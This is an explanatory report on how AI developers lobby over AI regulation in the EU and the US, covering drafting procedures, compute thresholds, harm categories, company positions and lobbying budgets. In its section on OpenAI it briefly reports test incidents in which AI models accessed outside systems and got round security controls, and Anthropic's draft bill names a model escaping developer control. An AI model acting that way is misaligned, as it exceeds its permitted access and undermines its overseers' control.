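# How AI Developers Lobby over AI Regulation, and How Regulators Weigh Near-Term Harms against Long-Term Risks

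## How AI laws are drafted, and the terms of the dispute

Companies and other organised interests lobby to shape the laws that govern artificial intelligence. The businesses with the most at stake are the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the base for other companies' products. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. They became more involved in lawmaking after 2022, when European governments began to argue over whether the EU's planned AI Act should cover such models at all. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The US Congress has not passed a comparable statute, but California, New York and Illinois have written laws for the most advanced models.

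Lawmakers in all these places have had to decide whether the legal duties fall on the company that trains a model or the company that uses it, and which harms to deal with first. Some people want to prioritize harms that already occur, such as biased hiring, while others worry more about catastrophes that more capable systems could cause. These decisions become wording in a legal text, which different people draft at different stages.

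### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the right to propose EU laws, so its officials write the first version. Before publishing the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, they collected 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, another 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn and 106 from a panel of small firms. They also held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders. They carried out no impact assessment, reasoning that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. One amendment would have ended companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with ("AI literacy", in the Act's terms) and left it to the Commission and national governments to promote such knowledge. That clause had changed considerably by the end of the legislative process.

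A proposal goes to two bodies that must agree on identical wording. One is the Council, which represents the 27 national governments. Civil servants do most of the work there, and the government that holds the rotating presidency circulates a compromise text, collects reactions and writes another. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records one such round. Governments had eight days to reply, and 21 did, using a table with space for replacement wording beside each paragraph. Estonia objected to moving the literacy duty from companies to governments and supplied its own sentence. Spain had proposed a new prohibition, Ireland backed a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, and Finland warned that new bans would delay everything else. The document is marked "LIMITE", which restricts it to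 officials, so a company that wanted to change the text at this point would normally have needed a government's help.

The other body is the European Parliament. A committee takes charge of the proposal, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's amendments. Each of the other political groups can appoint a "shadow" rapporteur to follow the proposal. Committees normally meet in public. Two committees shared the work on the Digital Omnibus, with one rapporteur from the centre-right group and one from the liberals.

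Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they negotiate in a trilogue, a closed meeting that also includes the Commission. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) reports 973 such meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, which is chaired by a committee chair or vice-chair and includes the shadow rapporteurs. Everyone works from a "four-column document", with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the wording they have provisionally agreed. Staff meet separately on technical points, though these are not always easy to distinguish from political ones. The Commission is supposed to mediate, but one expert cited by Del Monte found that it often defends its own draft instead. Outsiders see little of the negotiations. In 2018 an EU court criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes, and the European Ombudsman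 later found that the Council and the Commission were still too quick to withhold documents.

The text hardly changes after a trilogue. When the Digital Omnibus came to the full Parliament in June 2026, two political groups tabled fourteen amendments of their own, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). Parliament adopted only the amendment that contained the agreed compromise. The last step was for ministers to approve the text as an "A" item, without debate. The final law again puts the AI literacy duty on companies, but it requires them only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it. It also bans systems that generate intimate images without consent, a ban the Commission had not proposed.

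A finished law still leaves much for others to interpret. Commission officials write guidelines, which are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that tells makers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) describes how the experts drew on an open consultation and a separate workshop for model providers, then gave stakeholders two weeks to comment. The Commission can also change certain numbers and lists in the Act through "delegated acts", which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

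Lawmakers can also amend the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus only fifteen months after the Act entered into force, and the amendment postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027.

### American states and federal agencies

In American states, a bill's author or sponsor is a legislator, whose staff write the bill with the legislature's lawyers and often with the outside groups that asked for it. Committees in each chamber hold public hearings where companies and advocates testify. The author's staff usually negotiate amendments in private before the hearings, accepting changes to win votes or quiet an opponent. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor signs or vetoes it.

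Governors have no formal power to write bills, but legislators who fear a veto pay attention to what the governor's office wants. In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. A veto can also lead to a new draft. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, and then asked a group of experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

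Federal agencies can make rules only where Congress has given them the power. Agency staff write a draft, a White House office reviews the more important ones and may hear from outside parties, and the agency then publishes the draft for public comment. The agency must respond to the significant points when it issues the final rule, and opponents can sue. Because the comments are normally public, readers can compare what a company asked for with what it got, which is much harder to do with an EU trilogue. Agencies can sometimes skip the draft by issuing an "interim final rule". Presidents can avoid this process with an executive order, but a later president can revoke it. President Biden's order of October 2023 set reporting duties for developers of the largest models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

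### From the model to the job applicant

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a hiring tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A retailer buys the tool, and its recruiters interview the people at the top of the list. An applicant near the bottom hears nothing more. If the ranking disadvantages women, the cause could be the data behind the model, the software firm's design or the way the retailer set the criteria, and the applicant is unlikely to be able to tell which.

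The AI Act gives these parties legal names, which are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of tasks and can go into many products. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, and is called a "downstream provider" because it builds on a model. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. American laws mostly use "developer" where the EU uses "provider".

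Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is for, and has little to do with how powerful the underlying model is. A system qualifies if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, or if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products. In the European Commission's draft examples for recruitment, a tool that scores candidates and produces a "top 5" is high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. A program that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, nor is one that helps applicants improve their own CVs, since the employer has no control over it.

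If the retailer skips the software firm and gives the CVs to a general chatbot, responsibility for a rejected applicant is harder to assign and can depend on how the chatbot's maker describes the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who changes an existing system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, here the retailer, can take on a provider's duties. But if the maker presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude uses such as hiring, the chatbot counts as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion.

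The developer has its own duties, whatever the software firm does with the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must tell the firm what the model can and cannot do, and give it information about the training data. The firm may train the model further ("fine-tuning") without becoming a model provider itself, unless the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

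### What a compute threshold counts

Regulators measure that computation, or "compute", as the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that a computer performs while training a model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which extra duties apply to a model. In the EU, training with more than 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, indicates that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, a category for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The exact meaning of that category is in dispute. Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

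Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take roughly 53,000 A100s running for a week, or about 4,000 running for three months.

Drafters like thresholds based on training compute for practical reasons. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The firm that rents out the computers can check the figure. Compute rises with cost, so the thresholds mostly exclude small companies, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. SB 1047 set a threshold on cost itself, at $100 million in training expenses.

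Compute is only a proxy for danger, and Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, want regulators to use them as a first filter and then choose each model's safeguards based on closer tests. They note that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can get similar abilities with far less computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. It also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts this computation.

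A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because more companies cross it as training runs grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and the Act gives it the power. It is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a dangerous model may need less compute than before, while evidence that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless is a reason to raise it. Either change would be a technical update, but it would also decide which companies are regulated.

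### Near-term harm and long-term risk

"Near-term harm" usually means harm that already occurs or is well documented, such as biased hiring, misuse of personal data or unlicensed copying of creative work. "Long-term risk" means severe harm that people expect mainly from more capable future systems, above all the loss of human control over them. The terms are convenient, but they combine timing, severity and strength of evidence, which need not go together.

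Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found writers using "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme. Today's systems can have effects that last for decades, for instance if automated decisions entrench an existing inequality. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects to "near-term", arguing that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and that the word can make people who work on them sound short-sighted.

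Job loss shows how hard it is to separate near-term harms from long-term risks. A clerk whose employer replaces her with software has suffered a near-term harm. The replacement of most office work by later systems would be a long-term risk, but it is the same kind of harm on a larger scale. Cyberattacks are similar. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals and state-linked groups already using AI tools in real attacks, while the attacks that worry governments most have yet to happen. The report treats both job loss and cyberattacks as "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Its new scope excludes bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, but includes AI-assisted fraud, which is just as much a present harm, so timing does not explain what the report covers.

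It is more useful to ask how well documented a harm is, how severe it could be and how widely it would spread than to ask whether it is near-term or long-term. A retailer's biased ranking of job applicants can be documented and is serious for the people it excludes, but it is confined to one employer. If hundreds of employers buy tools built on the same model, the same applicant may be rejected by all of them, and the discrimination becomes as widespread as the harms people associate with systemic risk. Loss of human control over AI would be extremely severe and widespread, but the evidence for it is much thinner and experts interpret it differently. Cyberattacks fall somewhere between, and their position changes as reports of real cases accumulate.

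The EU Act defines both risk and systemic risk without regard to when a harm occurs. Risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity. Systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a harm that is already happening can qualify if it comes from the most capable models and can spread at scale.

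## What AI developers ask lawmakers for

AI developers make much the same five requests wherever lawmakers consult them. They want the law to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, and to limit any duties on models to the largest ones. They prefer published safety plans to licences, liability or prior approval. They also want one national law and permission to train on publicly available data. The first two requests are in tension, because accepting duties for the largest models means accepting that some rules should apply to models.

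Many companies put these requests in writing in early 2025, when the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a national strategy for AI. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) studies the replies, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and several venture capital firms.

### The five requests and the reasons for them

Those who favor regulating uses of AI point out that one model can serve thousands of purposes. Google told the White House that an autocorrect feature does not carry the same risks as a healthcare application in an emergency room. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wants the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors". It argues that rules about a model's mathematics would not change whether a criminal is liable for using the model to commit fraud.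 If a retailer's hiring tool ranked women unfairly, the retailer would be liable under discrimination law, whichever model the tool used.

But the retailer cannot repair a fault in the model. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that products can inherit a model's biases and errors, and that nobody may notice until the products are in use. The policy researcher Dean Ball does not object in principle to regulating uses, but he thinks it can easily become onerous and would not be enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws and strengthening the model against users who try to bypass its safeguards.

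Developers who accept such duties want lawmakers to limit them to the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. Few companies build these models, so Ball expects that a government could monitor them without hiring many more staff, and start-ups would stay outside the law. But fixed thresholds go out of date, and Ball adds that developers now change their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. He would regulate the company instead, including the models it uses only internally.

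The third request concerns what the law should make those companies do. Under a licensing system, a company may not sell a model until it has convinced an authority that the model meets the requirements. Under a disclosure law, it may sell the model but must publish its plan for testing for serious dangers, and the authorities can then hold it to that plan. The best argument for disclosure is that nobody yet has good answers to many of the questions an official would have to answer before granting a licence. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a capable regulator. He cites the agency that enforces chip export controls, which has too little money and outdated computers despite broad political support.

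Companies resist liability because they could end up paying for what a stranger does with their product. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Google warned the White House against making developers responsible for misuse by customers. True Ventures, another venture capital firm, said that start-ups could not afford the risk. Without liability, though, a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has little to lose. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that disclosure and liability are not enough. Lawsuits work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, it says, which is impossible after a large enough catastrophe, so the government must license models before release.

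The industry agrees most on its request for one national law. Developers sell the same model in every state, and Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan* reported that OpenAI had counted nearly 800 state AI bills in the first months of 2025. The policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, thinks differing state rules hurt start-ups most. OpenAI has since added that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. Civil society groups are more inclined to welcome state experiments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that state legislatures had begun to address fairness, and that a federal law could override their work without replacing it.

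OpenAI and Google want the law to let them train models on copyrighted material without a licence. Their main reason is competition with Chinese developers, who may not face the same limits. Publishers and artists reply that companies should pay for what they copy.

### Where the companies stand

OpenAI has changed its requests most often. In a 2022 white paper it told EU officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license AI companies. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) cites his proposal as an example of the licensing approach. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 it asked the White House for voluntary standards, easier access to government contracts for companies that adopted them, and a federal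 override of state bills like SB 1047.

In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). In June Sam Altman urged members of Congress to reject government approval of models before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, abandoning the proposal he made to the Senate three years earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

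Then the company began to ask for stricter rules. In August it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) called this a break with the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation. On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a call for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". In the same post, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists what the company wants in the federal law:

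- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents
- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended
- prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls
- evaluations of alignment that a model must pass before deployment

Shah's Reuters report, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, links OpenAI's proposal for mandatory national rules to incidents in which models from several developers, including OpenAI, accessed outside systems during tests. A week later Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Around the time of the November elections, Lehane was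 also promoting mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems, according to *Limity dla sztucznej inteligencji. Nowy plan lidera* from the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

Although the evaluations that OpenAI requested in September sound like the prior approval that Altman had rejected in June, the two positions are compatible if nobody in government has to give permission. A law could require a model to pass set tests, with an outside assessor checking the results, and still let the company decide whether to release it. Ball praised OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law on similar grounds. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that leaving the tests to a civilian agency and keeping them mostly unclassified would prevent them from becoming a licensing regime.

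Anthropic has been more consistent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate in July 2023. In March 2025 the company told the White House that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It also wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and to tighten controls on chip exports.

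By October 2026, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill that would let federal authorities block the most dangerous models and require developers to test their models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, an AFP report. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that a model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt.

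The draft would let a company release its model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it, whereas a licensing system would require the company to make its case first. The government could not use this power against a biased hiring tool, however many people the tool affected. Truthout also objects that developers might pay the evaluators who judge their models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, considered the draft "pretty reasonable" and an improvement on what other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

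AFP saw a contradiction between the draft, which would override some state laws, and Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the draft is too weak to count as a strong law, and its critics dispute its strength.

On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules and cited their own decisions to pause testing and releases (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). But voluntary promises are still popular, and in September six AI and chip companies signed a non-binding joint commitment at the White House.

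Google, Microsoft and Meta set out their requests to the White House in March 2025, before the incidents that preceded OpenAI's change of course. In 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked for more regulation and recommended the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as a model. By 2025, Google wanted the federal government to preempt state laws on the most advanced models. It opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets but was willing to publish technical reports on its models.

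Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models in May 2023. In its 2025 submission, it asked for risk-based regulation, sector by sector, under existing laws. It also endorsed the voluntary framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, and asked for the agency to be properly funded. Meta's requests follow from its practice of giving away model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It released Llama 2 for free commercial use in July 2023, and in 2025 it asked the White House to promote open models abroad and not to restrict their export. It also complained that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment".

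Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. The French developer Mistral argued during the final negotiations on the AI Act in 2023 that the law should regulate products but not the underlying models. It signed the whole Code in 2025, but its chief executive also joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone the Act's main duties.

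Andreessen Horowitz has changed its position the least. It still opposes restrictions based on risks that have not materialised, and says it speaks for "Little Tech", the start-ups that would have to pay for compliance. Its founders also fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funds the super PAC, but with his own money, and OpenAI itself supports several state bills. The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington* (2026) concludes that lawmakers can no longer treat the technology industry as a single lobby.

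### The comments on the AI Action Plan

The split was already visible in the 10,068 comments the White House published in April 2025. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of them closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital interests, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology and eleven from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. For the full set, they used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the commenters into three groups and assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews".

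| Worldview | What the label means | Examples from the close reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Fast development, few rules, competition with China | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Google |
| Open AI innovator | Open-source models and open data | Meta, IBM |
| Safety advocate | Preventing long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
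| Public interest AI | Rights, inclusion and public welfare | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft |

The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech", which includes venture capital, and 9,318 from "Civil Society", which includes private individuals, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase. There were 18,703 labels in total, because 463 of the civil society comments had only one valid label.

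Carvão and colleagues found that almost all the companies wanted American leadership and light regulation. Most did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. Companies also rarely mentioned discrimination or equity, the main subjects of civil rights groups' submissions. Most developers therefore left out both documented harms and feared catastrophes.

A separate analysis supports that finding. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations, which were the most likely to contain substantive ideas. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

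The two readings treat comments from the public very differently. IFP found that individuals sent about 93% of the comments, that about 95% of those related to copyright, and that over 90% were extremely short and had no substance. Carvão and colleagues kept nearly all of them, so their "Civil Society" group consists mostly of individuals, many of them angry about the use of artists' work. Even so, the researchers had no worldview for copyright and told the model to file creators' concerns under public interest. They call the comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but people chose for themselves whether to write.

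The labels behind the totals are also uncertain. Before choosing Gemini, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution for about 99% of comments, but on the worldview for only about 85%. Even where they agreed, both could have been wrong. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had counted as the company's, but they give no accuracy rate against a sample labelled by people.

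Later research suggests that language models are weakest at this kind of sorting. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four newer models read 1,260 public comments on a US food assistance rule. All four correctly identified support or opposition in 93% to 96% of a human-labelled sample. When asked to name each comment's main argument, the models produced different numbers of themes, from about 137 to 237 on average, and the themes had little wording in common across models. Some of that gap may come from different words for the same idea. When the models had to choose from a fixed list of categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared from the results, but the researchers conclude that the list had hidden them without resolving them. The six worldviews are also a fixed list, so they may hide disagreements in the same way.

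The wording of the categories could have made safety advocacy look rarer than it was. Under the instructions, Gemini was to classify any comment about American leadership in international competition as that of a national security hawk, and "containment" was listed as a typical phrase of both hawks and safety advocates. A company that wanted dangerous models tested because China might steal them could therefore fall into either group. Anthropic made much the same argument, and the close reading puts it in both. Intel appears as a safety advocate largely because it recommended secure hardware, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

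The timing of the companies' submissions matters more for judging what they think in 2026. They were writing to an administration that had already promised to remove "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so they had good reason to stress growth. Eighteen months later, OpenAI, classed as accelerationist in this study, was asking for mandatory evaluations.

### Do developers want rules that keep rivals out?

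When a large company asks for regulation, its rivals tend to suspect that it wants the rules to burden them. The idea has a long history in economics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture. He held that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they can protect large firms. If an annual audit, including the staff to prepare for it, costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most advanced models already tends towards monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs little, and that more barriers to entry would strengthen that tendency. They mention analysts who suspected that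 Pichai admired the GDPR because Google could afford to comply with it more easily than smaller companies. They also note that proposals by OpenAI researchers, such as limits on using large amounts of computing power, would favour established companies whatever the intention.

Prior approval would probably limit competition the most. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* predicts that licensing would shut out many potential competitors. *Certified Safe* (2024) adds that larger firms can benefit without lobbying, since firms that submit more products for approval tend to get faster decisions and need to supply less evidence.

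Ball disagrees about the motive. He writes that over the past few decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to seek rules that would shield them from competitors. He worries more that groups such as lawyers, healthcare providers and media companies could use a central AI regulator to protect their work from automation. His only evidence about technology firms is a footnote on how Amazon grew by working around existing antitrust law, which doesn't show that Amazon never sought new rules.

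Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the EU to put duties on the firms that build products from general-purpose models instead of on the models' developers. This was a poor way to keep rivals out, because it would have spared new developers too. It would instead have burdened the developers' customers.

Resistance to costly rules explains most of what OpenAI asked for until the middle of 2026. Its record does not look like a campaign for barriers to entry either. A company seeking such barriers would have kept supporting licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and later rejected. It would also have wanted the rules to cover small firms, but in its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI urged California to keep supporting smaller developers and start-ups.

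The list of September 2026 is harder to defend against the charge. The Next Web points out that a well-funded developer already does everything on it, while a smaller one would have to "build a department" to comply. Any monitoring duty that extended to customers could be especially difficult for developers of open models, who, Ball notes, often cannot see how people use a model once it is public. However, OpenAI requested written notice of the kind of failure it had just suffered, which would expose it to at least as much scrutiny as its competitors. Andreessen Horowitz, which makes the case for "Little Tech", has itself invested in the start-ups that would gain from lighter rules.

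Whatever developers' motives for seeking regulation, its effect on competition depends mainly on where Congress sets the threshold. A $5 million audit would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but if the same duty applied to a start-up that adapts someone else's model for $2 million, the audit would cost more than the product. Vipra and Korinek, whose work supplies much of the argument about barriers to entry, still want governments to regulate the dominant developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and non-discrimination, while keeping the market open to newcomers.

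## How developers reach the drafters, and how influence can be shown

Developers lobby drafters in private meetings, in written comments and through trade associations, and they also hire lobbyists. Trade groups pay for trips by legislative staff, and some executives and investors finance election campaigns. Researchers can count much of this activity from public records. It is much harder to show whether any of it changed a law, and many claims about the power of lobbying rest on the counts alone.

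### Private meetings

Senior European Commission officials register their meetings with lobbyists, so campaigners can work out whom they meet most. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put industry's share of these officials' 2023 meetings on AI at 86% in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a press release issued during the final negotiations that year. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives 77%, citing a later publication by the same group. The lower figure is probably better, since the press release appeared before the year was over.

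Members of the European Parliament held 565 meetings on the AI Act with business interests. This figure includes any business with a stake in the Act, not only companies that develop models. A high share of meetings with industry does not prove that officials favoured it, because companies may have asked for meetings more often, or officials may have needed technical explanations from them.

Who attends meetings can matter more than how many take place. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to see commissioners and heads of state. Mistral opened a Brussels office and put Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. According to the group, President Macron listened to him.

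Members of the US Congress publish no comparable list of their meetings, so researchers learn about them mainly from interviews. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Others described dinners and social events. One recalled that a top aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

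### Lobbyists and their budgets

Organisations that lobby the US federal government report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which institutions they contacted. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

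The companies' own filings add up to less, $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the same quarter has two totals. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, which would count their fees twice because a client's own figure normally includes them.

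Both totals are small compared with the lobbying budget of an established technology company. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), about as much as the other three companies reported in total. The table compares Meta's 2026 spending with that of the two AI developers, in millions of dollars. The first-half figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and, for Anthropic's second quarter, from the half-year total in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

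| Company | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Its quarterly spending has grown almost sixfold in eighteen months, to roughly the level Microsoft has kept up since 2021. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, reports that Microsoft spent at least $2 million a quarter over that period and Google usually more than $3 million.

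Some of this money pays for lobbying on subjects other than rules for AI models. Nvidia's lobbyists discussed 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including children's online safety, chip exports and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI raised copyright, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, and protection from antitrust law when developers share information with one another. Each company reports one total for all its lobbying, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on any single bill.

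PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reports that companies wanted to prevent tougher regulation and influence the rules on data centres and model testing. The government had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns, which gave developers a new reason to worry about release rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying as much to win government support as to deter regulation.

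Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 (cited in Wei and colleagues). A later Public Citizen analysis, described in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Sludge (2026), the news site that published Moore's article, also reports that the number of lobbyists who named data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025.

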